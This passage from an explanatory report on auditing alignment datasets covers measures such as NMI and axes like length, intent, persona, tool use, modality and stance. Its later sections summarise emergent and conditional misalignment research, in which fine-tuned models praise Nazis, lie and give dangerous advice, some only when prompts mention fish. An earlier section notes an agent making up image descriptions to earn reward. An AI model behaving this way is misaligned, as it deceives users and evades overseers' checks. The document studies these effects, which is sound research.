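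NMI(X, Y) = 2 × I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y)).

H(X) and H(Y) are the entropies of the two axes, or how uncertain someone is about each tag before seeing anything. I(X; Y) is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing one tag reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ],

where p(x, y) is the share of items with both values and the sum runs over every pair of values.

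Here are 100 invented conversations:

| | Technical | Everyday |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 10 |
| Cookery | 10 | 40 |

Each row and each column adds up to 50, so each axis has an entropy of one bit. If topic and vocabulary were unrelated, every cell would hold 25. Each cell with 40 conversations contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.271, and each cell with 10 contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or −0.132. The four contributions add up to a mutual information of 0.278 bits, so NMI is 2 × 0.278 / (1 + 1), or about 0.28.

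The NMI is only 0.28, even though someone who knows the topic can predict the vocabulary correctly 80% of the time. In a table of this shape, an NMI of 0.10 corresponds to guessing correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so it still indicates a weak relationship.

NMI can also understate how redundant an axis is. Suppose four equally common narrow topics are split evenly between two broad ones. The narrow topic determines the broad one, so a broad-topic axis adds no information. But the entropies are two bits and one bit, and the mutual information is one bit, so NMI is 2/3, well below its maximum of 1. Conditional entropy does show the redundancy, because H(broad topic | narrow topic) is zero.

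NMI also compares only two axes at a time. Suppose users and replies each use English or French, and all four combinations are equally common. A proposed axis records whether the reply is in the user's language. Its NMI with each of the two language axes is zero, but together they determine it. An auditor who relied on pairwise scores would add an axis that contributes no new information.

NMI, like H, should be calculated over the target population, because an axis that is constant in the dataset has an NMI of zero with every other axis.

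### Topic and format in WebOrganizer

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, a scheme that classifies pre-training web pages on two axes, topic and format, with 24 categories each. Formats include tutorials, news articles, product pages and academic writing. They labelled a collection of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and found an NMI of about 0.10 between the axes. Most pairs of topic and format occurred about as often as expected by chance. They single out one exception, the pairing of software development with documentation.

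They also grouped the pages automatically by the similarity of their numerical representations. The 24 resulting clusters had an NMI of 0.46 with topic but only 0.13 with format, and using 576 clusters barely changed these scores. An auditor who added such clusters as a new axis would mostly be recording topic again.

The researchers then tested whether the two axes were useful for choosing training data. For each axis, they trained 512 small models on different mixtures of categories and used the results to predict which mixture would give the best scores on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They then trained larger models, with about a billion parameters, on pages chosen to match the predicted mixtures.

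They combined the axes by multiplying the shares. The target topic mixture was 25.5% science and technology (up from 4.1% in the collection) and the target format mixture was 20.3% tutorials (up from 3.6%), so the target for science and technology tutorials was about 5.2%.

| Basis for choosing pages | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random sample) | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
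| Automatic clusters | 31.8 | 59.4 | 53.2 |
| Topic | 31.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Format | 31.7 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| Topic and format | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |

Choosing by topic raised the average by 2.1 points, choosing by format raised it by 1.8, and using both raised it by 3.0. The gains overlap a little, since they would otherwise add up to 3.9, but using both still did better than using topic alone. On HellaSwag, choosing by topic made scores slightly worse, while choosing by format raised them by 3.4 points. Someone who had recorded only topic would not have found that improvement.

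This is decent evidence that format was worth recording for this purpose. But the models were small, and Wettig and colleagues warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models. The experiment also used pre-training pages, not alignment data.

A further experiment suggests that topic and format leave out something important. The researchers took two existing filters that select high-quality pages and replaced each with a random choice of pages in the same proportions of topic and format. This kept 84% of the average gain for FineWeb-Edu, which selects for educational value, but only 35% for DCLM-fasttext, which selects text resembling a set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Most of the benefit of DCLM-fasttext therefore seems to come from differences between pages with the same topic and format. The researchers mention spelling and factual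 errors as examples of what their axes don't capture.

### Three measures in Essential-Web

Hojel and colleagues labelled 23.6 billion web pages on twelve axes, which they call "categories". They propose measures for three properties of a good scheme:

- Orthogonality means that the axes don't repeat each other. They measure it by the average NMI between pairs of axes, which was 0.079 on 2,017 random pages and 0.083 on 871 science and technology pages.
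- Correctness means that labellers agree on the tags. They measure it by kappa, which averaged 0.74 on both sets of pages.
- Expressivity means that people can use the tags to pick out the pages they want. They measure it by the share of pages from hand-picked coding or maths websites that a filter on the tags retrieves. Subject tags alone found 96.5% of the coding pages while keeping 7.5% of all pages, and 98.0% of the maths pages while keeping only 0.5%.

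These figures are for the large teacher model. A much smaller model, trained to imitate it, labelled the full dataset and had slightly lower average agreement.

Three of the twelve axes are levels of one subject classification, so a page tagged "algebra" is automatically also under "mathematics" and "science". Two more both record the type of page, one of them copied from WebOrganizer. The orthogonality average leaves out two subject levels and one page-type axis (the paper is inconsistent about which page-type axis). This is reasonable because the excluded axes obviously overlap with others, but the low average therefore describes only nine of the twelve axes.

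Low NMI can also be a sign of bad labels, so orthogonality is worth little without a check on correctness. If a model assigned tags at random, they would be unrelated to every other axis and would look perfectly orthogonal. In practice, the smaller model's labels were unreliable on the axis for leftover web code and similar debris, where its kappa on random pages was only 0.27, compared with 0.74 for its teacher.

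Even with accurate labels, a low NMI shows only that two axes differ, not that either matters. An axis for whether a text has an even or odd number of letters would also score close to zero against topic. None of the three measures tests for an axis that nobody included. The expressivity test comes closest, but it covers only coding and maths, which the researchers chose in advance and the subject axis already recorded.

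### Whether the distinction is only notation

A set of axes can be combined into a single list. Wettig and colleagues, for example, described their 24 topics and 24 formats as one taxonomy of 576 pairs. Length could be merged into the topic list in the same way, with categories such as "law, one turn" and "law, six or more turns". Someone could therefore argue that a missing axis is just many missing categories.

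The objection is partly right. A single list contains the same information as two separate axes, but only if it includes all 576 pairs of topic and format. If the list has just the 24 topics and 24 formats as 48 separate labels, a page given only one label loses either its topic or its format, as happens to a multi-turn fare question in the kiosk test. Someone also has to know about both axes already to write out the full list.

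The entropy definition doesn't depend on the notation either, because H(g | f₁, …, fₖ) depends on which items the tags separate. If two conversations of different lengths both have the tag "law", length is missing, whether "law" is a value on a topic axis or one entry in a long list.

A missing axis can also be described as a list in which every category is too coarse, but it's useful to know that the categories are all too coarse in the same respect. If "law", "medicine" and "cookery" each mix short and long conversations, an auditor who notices this can fix all three by recording length. If the three were too coarse for unrelated reasons, the auditor would have to work out how to split each one.

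Separate axes can also save work. Wettig and colleagues judged that finding a good mixture of 576 topic-format pairs directly would take a lot of compute and be sensitive to noise. Instead, they found one mixture for topic and another for format and multiplied the two, which was possible only because they had kept topic and format as separate axes.

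## Six axes that topic taxonomies leave out

A topic tag such as "law" records what a conversation is about. It usually doesn't determine the conversation's length, the user's intent, the assistant's persona and tool use, the modality (text, images or sound), or the stance anyone takes, so these six are good candidates for missing axes. Language is another obvious candidate, and a dataset for a specialised product may need an axis specific to that product.

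Auditors can get an item's value on an axis in three ways. They can compute it from the item, as with the number of messages. They can ask a person or a model to judge it, as with intent. Or they can take it from metadata, which is information recorded alongside the text, such as a log of which tools were switched on. Auditors can add computed or judged values at any time, but they usually can't recover metadata that nobody saved.

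### Conversation length

Length can mean the number of turns or the number of tokens, and an auditor should store both because they can rank a pair of conversations in opposite orders. Suppose two conversations are both tagged "law". In the first, a tenant asks eight short questions about a deposit, and the questions and replies total 1,200 tokens. In the second, a tenant pastes in a 20,000-token lease and asks for a summary. The first is eight times as long in turns, while the second is more than 16 times as long in tokens. The first also requires the model to keep track of earlier messages, while the second requires it to find things in a long document.

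Both are easy to compute, but "turn" needs a definition. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset of real conversations, has a median of eight turns, compared with two in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, both large public collections of chatbot conversations. Two turns here presumably means one message and one reply, which many schemes call single-turn.

Agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, make turns even harder to count. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026), which describes the training of an office agent called Occamy-1.0, defines a turn as one input to the model, its output, and any tool events that result. If a user makes one request and the agent calls its model 12 times before replying, the conversation has one turn, two turns or 12, depending on the definition. The software around an agent may also summarise or cut the earlier history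 when it gets too long, so a run can be longer than what the model sees at any one time.

Djuhera and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to label Tulu and SmolTalk, and added a field to Magpie that records whether each conversation is single-turn or multi-turn. The task counts suggest that both datasets have plenty of technical material, since maths and coding make up about half of Tulu and over a third of SmolTalk (23% maths and 13% coding). But Tulu is 95% single-turn, while SmolTalk is 70% multi-turn. Tulu has almost no multi-turn maths, although it has roughly 340,000 maths items. An auditor who looked only at the task counts would probably not have thought to check maths for a gap.

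The two-value field is still coarse. Most of SmolTalk's multi-turn maths and coding comes from one source, whose conversations on those subjects have three turns, so the "multi-turn" label doesn't show that SmolTalk has long conversations about maths.

Public collections of real chats give a rough idea of whether Tulu's 5% multi-turn share is too low. According to *ThoughtTrace*, two-turn conversations make up over 60% of WildChat and 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. If two turns means one prompt and one reply, under 40% of WildChat conversations and about a third of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M ran longer. Neither collection perfectly represents what people ask any particular assistant, but the difference from Tulu is large enough to take seriously.

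A turn count also doesn't show whether the turns depend on each other, since a ten-turn conversation can be ten unrelated questions. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) uses four labels for follow-up messages, based on whether they extend the previous task, retry or revise it, ask for a variant, or start something completely new. A labeller has to judge which one applies, but this is worth the effort if the audit is about how well a model retains what the user said earlier.

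### User intent

Intent is what the user is trying to achieve, while task type is the operation they ask for. Suppose two people each ask for a summary of an article about statins. One is deciding whether to take them, and the other has a pharmacology exam. Both requests have the topic "medicine" and the task type "summarising", but a good summary would say more about side effects for the first person and more about how the drugs work for the second.

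Many schemes use "intent" to mean something closer to task type. For example, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) records nine intents, including summarisation and information lookup, separately from 30 subject areas. This is better than recording topic alone, but "summarisation" still doesn't distinguish the patient from the student.

Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, developed a much more detailed scheme, known as TUNA. They followed the method of Nickerson and colleagues and chose as their meta-characteristic the question "What is the user asking of the AI system?" The work went in stages:

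1. Three researchers read 200 conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT (another public collection), without a fixed list, and noted the kinds of request they saw.
2. They coded 200 more together, and one of them coded another 499.
3. They searched earlier research for kinds of request that were rare in their sample, such as trying to identify something half remembered.
4. They grouped the results into 57 request types, 14 broader "strategies" and six "modes", such as information seeking, content creation and social interaction.
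5. One researcher applied the scheme to 294 new conversations, with 1,247 user turns.

Every turn in the last stage fitted the scheme, and no new mode or strategy appeared. This is decent evidence that few broad categories are missing, at least for conversations from those two collections. However, the labeller had helped to write the scheme, so the test wasn't fully independent, and awkward cases could be labelled "uninterpretable". The test also couldn't reveal a missing axis, because turns can still fit the existing categories when an axis is missing.

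TUNA adds detail about what the user is doing at each turn, which a topic tag leaves out. In one of its example conversations, a person with a job considers retaking a college entrance exam to study medicine. A topic scheme might label the conversation "education". Shelby and colleagues label each user turn, which shows the person asking whether the plan is feasible, expressing regret, asking for recommended universities, asking how to register, and finally checking a fact. They treat topic as a separate layer that an auditor can add.

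However, TUNA deliberately records the user's visible action and not the motive, because Shelby and colleagues found that motives are often impossible to see in the text. A request for malware and a request for a harmless script both count as "functional content generation". Someone who asks for the population of Tokyo may want to know it or may be testing the system. This approach is reasonable for studying how people use chatbots, but an auditor of safety data will probably want a separate field for motive. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 150 studies and reports, recommends recording intent separately from risk and response type. For instance, a security teacher's request for sample malware might have harmless intent but high risk.

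A taxonomy can also record how much of a decision the user hands over to the AI. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses three levels: Inform, Shape and Act. "What do statins do?" would be Inform, "Should I take them?" would be Shape, and "Book me an appointment to get them" would be Act.

A coverage audit could use seven purpose labels: to learn, to decide, to make something, to pass the time, to test the system, to cause harm, and "not evident". Labellers should be able to choose more than one. They will often need "not evident", because the patient and the student might type the same words, and then only metadata or a question to the user could tell them apart.

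Labellers also need context from the conversation. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, classified one randomly chosen prompt per conversation but also gave the labelling model three other prompts from that conversation. Without them, a prompt like "give me 10 more" could mean almost anything.

Even with full conversations, models make a fair number of mistakes. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared a model's intent labels with the researchers' own on 90 conversations. The model found 88% of the intents the researchers had marked, but only 77% of the labels it gave were right. With nearly one label in four wrong, an empty category could easily appear to contain a few items.

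Intent is sometimes easier to label than topic, though. In *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of people who consult the chatbot Grok on social media, two research assistants labelled 500 exchanges and agreed more on intent (kappa 0.67) than on topic (0.56). This may be because the intents were mostly visible actions, such as asking for verification, and the topic label had to describe a whole thread.

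Developers who generate conversations with a simulated user can sometimes record the user's motive as metadata. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), the model that plays the user labels each of its own messages with an explicit intent (what the user asks for) and a latent intent (why the user is having the conversation). One message might combine "Information Seeking" with "Need for Security". The labels' accuracy depends on how consistent the simulator is, but nobody has to guess the motive afterwards.

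### Persona

"Persona" can mean who the user is, or claims to be, or it can mean the character or role the assistant adopts. Suppose one user writes, "I'm a retired teacher. How much tax will I pay on my pension?" Another asks the same question but tells the assistant to answer as a 1920s bank manager. Both items have the topic "tax", and a single yes-or-no persona field would be "yes" for both, although the first describes the user and the second gives the assistant a role.

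Shelby and colleagues use separate labels for "background information" and "persona directive". But these labels record only that the user gave some background, not what it was. Someone auditing a dataset could therefore count 5,000 items with background information without learning that all 5,000 users were students.

To record the content, an auditor could adapt *An Annotation Scheme and Classifier for Personal Facts in Dialogue* (2026), which classifies single facts about a speaker. Its categories include demographics and possessions, and it has a separate field for how long a fact is likely to hold. Most audits would need less detail, perhaps age group, occupation and knowledge of the subject, each with "not stated" as an option. Labellers should use that option freely, because if they guess someone's age from spelling mistakes, the counts will mostly reflect the labellers' stereotypes.

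The assistant's persona is easier to label when the dataset keeps the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the assistant. Otherwise, a labeller has to infer the role from the replies. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) sorts the contents of system prompts into seven topics, one of which is the assistant's identity and role. A persona field could take the values "none", "profession", "fictional character" and "company representative", and a second field could record whether the developer or the user chose the role.

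Some schemes partly cover this with a role-play category. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* finds role play or social simulation in 3.0% of WildChat conversations, 7.6% of ShareGPT and 9.3% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. These figures probably understate how often assistants have a persona, because an airline's customer service assistant has one even when the user only wants to change a flight.

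For generated data, a record of the user's persona may already exist. Djuhera and colleagues report that Tulu's makers filled some gaps with persona-based prompting, in which a model writes requests suited to a given kind of person. Persona varies in that part of Tulu, but it isn't among the tags that Djuhera and colleagues added, so it goes unrecorded. If Tulu's makers kept the persona descriptions, they could add a persona column with very little work.

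### Tool use

The tools an assistant could have used are often different from the ones it did use. Here are three invented items with the topic "currency exchange":

- The assistant has a search tool and looks up today's rate.
- The assistant has a search tool, but the user asks what an exchange rate is, so it answers without searching.
- The assistant has no tools and explains that it can't check today's rate.

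If a scheme records only the tools called, the second and third items look the same, even though only the second can teach a model when an available tool is unnecessary. The first and second look the same if it records only the tools available. An auditor needs both fields, and ideally the number of calls and how many failed.

The Accio Team found that even "available" can be ambiguous. They designed each practice task for Occamy-1.0 around certain tools and services, but some of these could be missing or replaced when the task was set up. They therefore record the "requested" tools in the design separately from the "realized" tools that are actually running. Suppose a set of tasks requests ten services, but one generic stand-in replaces three of them. If the agent calls two of the services that are running, the set has ten requested services, eight realized and two called. The Accio Team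 count the realized tools towards coverage, so that substitutions can't make the data look more varied than it is.

Their checks for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task) show why this precaution is sensible. Some generated tasks required the agent to interpret images when no working image service was available, but the agent could still earn a reward by making up a plausible description. Someone auditing only the requested tools would have counted those tasks as practice in image analysis.

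The Accio Team's full list of coverage axes is unusually broad. It includes subject area, type of environment, realized tools, how the steps of a task depend on each other, type of finished product, grading method, number of turns, length of the trajectory (the complete record of one agent's run) and recoveries from errors. The team also counts the tool calls in each demonstration. But it keeps the resulting figures in internal records, so outsiders can see what the team measured but not how evenly the data covers it.

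Li and colleagues propose ten fields that every dataset of agent trajectories should include:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Task state | Starting files, screen contents and software versions |
| Goal and constraints | What the user wants and which actions the rules forbid |
| Action schema | The available tools and the form of a valid call |
| Observations | What the tools returned, including screenshots and error messages |
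| State diffs | What changed, such as edited files or database entries |
| Failures and retries | Invalid actions, failed calls and attempts to recover |
| Terminal predicate | The test that decides whether the task is finished |
| Scaffold metadata | The software around the model, such as its memory and prompt template |
| Budget and sampling | Limits on tokens and time, and the number of attempts |
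| Lineage and split | Which model generated the data, how it was filtered, and whether it is for training or testing |

Li and colleagues mainly object that many datasets keep only a clean, successful transcript. If an agent tried a booking tool four times and the published transcript shows only the call that worked, an auditor will count one call and no failures. An auditor therefore needs a complete log to compute tool use. Li and colleagues based their recommendation of the ten fields on a survey, and they did not train any models to test how much each field helps.

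### Modality

Modality is the form that information takes, such as text, image, audio or video. One user might upload a photo of a yellowing tomato plant and get a written diagnosis. Another might describe a tomato plant and ask for a drawing that shows where to prune it. The first item requires a model to interpret an image, and the second requires it to produce one. The topic label "gardening" doesn't capture this difference, and neither does a field that records only whether an item contains an image, so input and output modality need separate fields.

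Modality also differs from layout. A table and a paragraph have different layouts, but both are text. Shelby and colleagues don't separate requests for new content by layout or media type, so requests for a poem and a painting could both be "creative content generation".

*Asking Grok* does record one output modality, but it lists "Image Generation" as one of nine intents, alongside "Humor". Each prompt can have only one label, even though a request for a funny picture fits both. A separate field for output modality would solve this problem, which the metro kiosk's list also has.

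Images can also reach a model when the user sends none, since an agent's tools may return screenshots. An auditor could therefore record separately which types of content the user sent, the tools returned and the assistant produced. Each record should allow more than one type because a single message can contain both text and a photo.

These values are easy to compute if the dataset includes the original files or markers where the files used to be. If it contains only text, the auditor needs metadata, because the question about the tomato plant becomes "What's wrong with this?" and a transcribed voice message looks like a typed one. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) uses system logs for 103,248 rounds of chat from 9,586 users to find the rounds in which someone uploaded an attachment or triggered a specific kind of output. It classifies only the remaining rounds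 from their wording.

A team may separate modalities in its tests but leave them out of its coverage counts. One test that the Accio Team used for Occamy-1.0 has text-only tasks, tasks that need a browser and tasks that need vision, but the team's coverage list for the training data has no entry for modality.

### Stance

Stance is the position someone takes towards a claim, a person or the assistant. People often confuse it with sentiment, which is whether a text sounds positive or negative. Suppose two users mention the same local news:

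- "I'm thrilled that the council is scrapping the bike lane."
- "I'm furious that the council is scrapping the bike lane."

Two texts about a bike lane can both have the topic "transport", with one positive in sentiment although its writer opposes the lane, and the other negative although its writer supports it. An auditor who used sentiment as a substitute for stance would record the wrong stance for both.

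A stance label makes sense only with a target. The first user is against the bike lane and in favour of the council's decision, so "in favour" alone would be ambiguous. A usable record includes who holds the stance (the user or the assistant), what it is about, and the position ("for", "against", "undecided" or "none expressed").

Recording the assistant's stance is particularly useful for preference pairs. Suppose the user makes a false claim in each of 500 pairs, and the preferred reply agrees with the user every time. Anyone who wants to avoid sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) would want to know this, but topic counts would not reveal it.

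Stance almost always needs a labeller's judgement, because people are often ironic or only imply their views. The exception is generated data in which a developer told the simulated user what to believe. That instruction is worth keeping as metadata.

None of the recent schemes here fully records stance, but several record parts of it. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations, labels user behaviour with terms that include "skeptical", "misinformed", "focused" and "exploratory". A user can be both skeptical, which is a stance, and misinformed, which means holding a false belief. The labels also don't specify what the user is skeptical about.

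*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) comes closest to recording a stance towards the assistant. It labels the relationship between the user and ChatGPT in each turn, whether users treat ChatGPT as if it were human, and whether ChatGPT steers the conversation. It labels topic separately. These labels describe how a user relates to the assistant but not what the user thinks of a particular answer, since someone can treat ChatGPT as a friend and still think its last answer was wrong.

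*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* has a separate set of labels for the user's feedback, which is another part of stance towards the assistant. The labelling model still often misfiled remarks such as "I like how detailed you are in this plan," so the researchers had to add a catch-all category to their identity labels to collect them. *Enjoy Your Talk* labels the simulated user's emotion at each turn, but that is closer to sentiment, which can't replace stance, as the example of the two users who wrote about the bike lane shows.

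### What four schemes record

The table below compares four schemes on the six axes. "Recorded" means the scheme has a field for the axis that applies to every item. "Partly" means the scheme covers only part of the axis or includes it in a list about something else. The entries for the Accio Team refer to the coverage list for their training data, and those for Li and colleagues refer to their recommendations.

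| Axis | Djuhera and colleagues | Shelby and colleagues | The Accio Team | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Recorded (two values) | Partly (labels each user turn) | Recorded | Partly (token and time limits) |
| Intent | Partly (task type) | Partly (visible action) | Partly (type of product) | Recorded |
| Persona | Partly (role-play category) | Partly (whether mentioned) | Absent | Absent |
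| Tool use | Absent | Absent | Recorded | Recorded |
| Modality | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly (screenshots from tools) |
| Stance | Absent | Partly (emotion and feedback) | Absent | Absent |

Some of these entries are close calls. TUNA has a request type called "autonomous task completion", with the example "Order me a pizza." TUNA still counts as missing the tool-use axis because the label applies whether or not the assistant has any way to place the order. The Accio Team vary the persona in their tasks, but they treat it as a surface detail, like names and dates, and leave it out of their coverage list.

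An axis may be marked "Absent" because the scheme's purpose didn't require it. For example, an agent that reconciles bank statements may rarely meet a user who argues with it, so its developers have little reason to record stance. As expected, the two schemes designed for agents record tool use, and the one designed to study users has the most detail on what people ask for. But combining schemes with different purposes doesn't necessarily fill every gap. An auditor who adopted all four would still have no field for whether the user typed a question, spoke it or sent a photo.

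## Whether an unrecorded axis changes how a model behaves

A missing axis matters only if it affects what a model learns or how well a test predicts what the model will do. For training data, the argument that it can has three steps:

1. Two datasets can have identical counts on every recorded tag and still differ on an axis that the scheme doesn't record.
2. Models trained on those two datasets can behave differently.
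3. Equal tag coverage therefore doesn't show that two datasets will have the same effect on a model.

A single pair of datasets can establish the conclusion if both premises are true of it. But one pair wouldn't show whether such pairs are common or which axes produce them, and an auditor with a limited budget needs to know both.

### Datasets with the same tags

The first premise is true almost by definition, since counts by topic don't depend on how long the conversations are. It is more doubtful that large datasets with the same topic counts would differ much in conversation length by accident. Real conversations vary in length, intent and other ways without anyone planning it. Suppose 5% of all conversations run past six turns, and two auditors each draw 100,000 at random. The share of long conversations in their samples will usually differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. An unrecorded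 axis is therefore much less of a concern for an auditor with a large random sample.

Most alignment datasets are not random samples. Tulu and SmolTalk are both very large, but Tulu is mostly single-turn and SmolTalk is mostly multi-turn, because people assembled each from chosen sources.

Synthetic data can vary even less. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, had language models write conversations in which an assistant either follows or ignores an instruction. One prompt asked for widely varied types of instruction, but also for exactly two messages of one to four sentences each. Someone auditing these conversations by type of instruction might rate them excellent, even though they are all short and have a single turn.

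Recorded tags can sometimes stand in for unrecorded ones. If coding conversations are usually long, two datasets with equal amounts of coding will be roughly matched on length. Conditional entropy measures how much uncertainty about the unrecorded tag remains once the recorded ones are known. But the relationship between the tags has to be the same in both datasets, and it won't be if one curator cuts every coding conversation to a single turn. Even when the relationship is the same, matching the recorded tags may not be enough. In the WebOrganizer experiments, matching topic and format reproduced most of one quality filter's benefit but only about a third of another's.

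### Insecure code and the teaching control

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 conference paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues. A later version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. The assistant answered each request with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention.

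The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

They also built two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same flawed code as the main dataset, but the users openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a secure coding course. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned.

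After training on the main dataset, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight questions about 20% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked those eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still far too high for an assistant that people rely on.

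Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1, a newer model. Both datasets contained the same coding tasks and flawed answers. They asked each of the eight questions 100 times and had a language model judge the answers, excluding any that were incoherent or contained code. They also asked the questions with a note saying the user was preparing materials for a class.

| Training data | Run | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, classroom wording |
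|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code nobody asked for | First | 57.7% | 64.1% |
| Flawed code nobody asked for | Second | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| Flawed code requested for teaching | First | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Flawed code requested for teaching | Second | 0.6% | 7.3% |

Training a model twice on very similar data can give different results, and the two runs for the unrequested code do differ a good deal, perhaps partly because the first used about 4,500 tasks and the second about 5,900. But on plain questions, results differ much more between the two kinds of data than between runs.

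A topic tag can't separate the two datasets, since every item in both is about programming. Both would fall under "coding and debugging" in Magpie's task categories. Tags for programming language or type of flaw would also match, because the answers are the same in both datasets. An intent tag could separate them if its values included "wants working code" and "wants flawed code as a teaching example".

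An auditor could record intent and still miss the difference between the two datasets, depending on which values the field allows. If the field records only whether the user means harm, the value would be "no" for both. The seven purpose labels suggested earlier for a coverage audit might also fail, because "to make something" could apply to both a programmer and a teacher.

It also isn't certain that intent caused the effect, because rewriting the request changed what the user wanted, whether the answer matched the request, and whether the assistant was hiding something. A tag for "the answer does what the user asked" would separate the datasets just as well. Topic tags capture none of these differences, so the argument still holds, but the experiment doesn't show which axis an auditor should add.

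The two datasets had very different effects on behavior outside coding, but a test of the models' coding would probably have missed the difference. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the teaching version wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original.

### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, collecting over a million answers. They counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs.

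Model size is probably not the whole explanation. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original study found its strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has only 32 billion parameters.

The length of training also affects whether a model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding task after eight of 40 steps, before it became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

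So the same difference in data can have a large effect on one model and none on another, or none after eight steps and a large one after 40. This is compatible with the second premise, which is only that models *can* behave differently. But nobody can determine the size of the effect from the dataset alone.

### Disagreement about the cause

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the experiment beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the subjects, but not after training on correct ones. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

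The users' questions were the same in all of these datasets, so neither a topic tag nor an intent tag could tell them apart. An auditor would need to record whether the answers were correct. In the teaching experiment, the requests changed while the answers stayed the same, so the two experiments point to different missing axes.

To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. They compared the features before and after training and found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This would fit the teaching control, because an assistant that slips flaws into someone's code resembles a malicious character, while one that supplies flawed examples on request doesn't.

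In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that, after training, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. They reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They took 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far the original model's internal representation of each prompt was from the average of the training prompts. The average rank correlation between this distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always falls as distance grows.

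That figure probably overstates the correlation a little. It uses the model layer with the strongest correlation and averages the prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. Still, the pattern also appeared in many other layers.

Their comparison with a real persona is weaker. When they told four models to act evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was only −0.08, which they take as evidence that emergent misalignment is different from a persona. But the four correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so one of the instructed models showed a pattern much like that of the fine-tuned models.

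Their most useful result for an auditor is that changing the format while keeping the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversational advice. Format is therefore another axis that can change the effect of training, and a tag for subject or correctness would not record it.

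The two explanations suggest different priorities for an audit. If the persona account is right, auditors should record what the answers imply about the assistant's character. If distance from the training data matters more, they should compare the form of the training examples with the situations in which people will use the model. The three-step argument doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

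Wang and colleagues also trained models on natural data written by people. This produced broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In the insecure-code dataset, by contrast, every answer has the same kind of fault. Its effect is probably close to the largest an unrecorded axis can have, and a typical mixed dataset should have a smaller one.

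### Test questions can lack an axis too

The same argument applies to evaluation. A model can pass one set of test questions and fail another that covers the same topics but differs on an unrecorded axis.

Dubiński and colleagues show that an unrecorded axis can change how a model behaves. They trained GPT-4o on a recipe dataset in which 20% of the recipes contained fish or seafood and a poisonous ingredient, while the other 80% were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The rate was 8.7% when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

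A model shows "conditional misalignment" when it misbehaves only if something in the prompt resembles the bad training data. If the harmful recipes in a dataset are all fish recipes, an auditor could record both fish and harmfulness and still overlook the cause of the misbehavior. Separate counts would show that 20% of the recipes are for fish and 20% are harmful, but not that these are the same recipes. To find that out, the auditor would have to count how many recipes are both.

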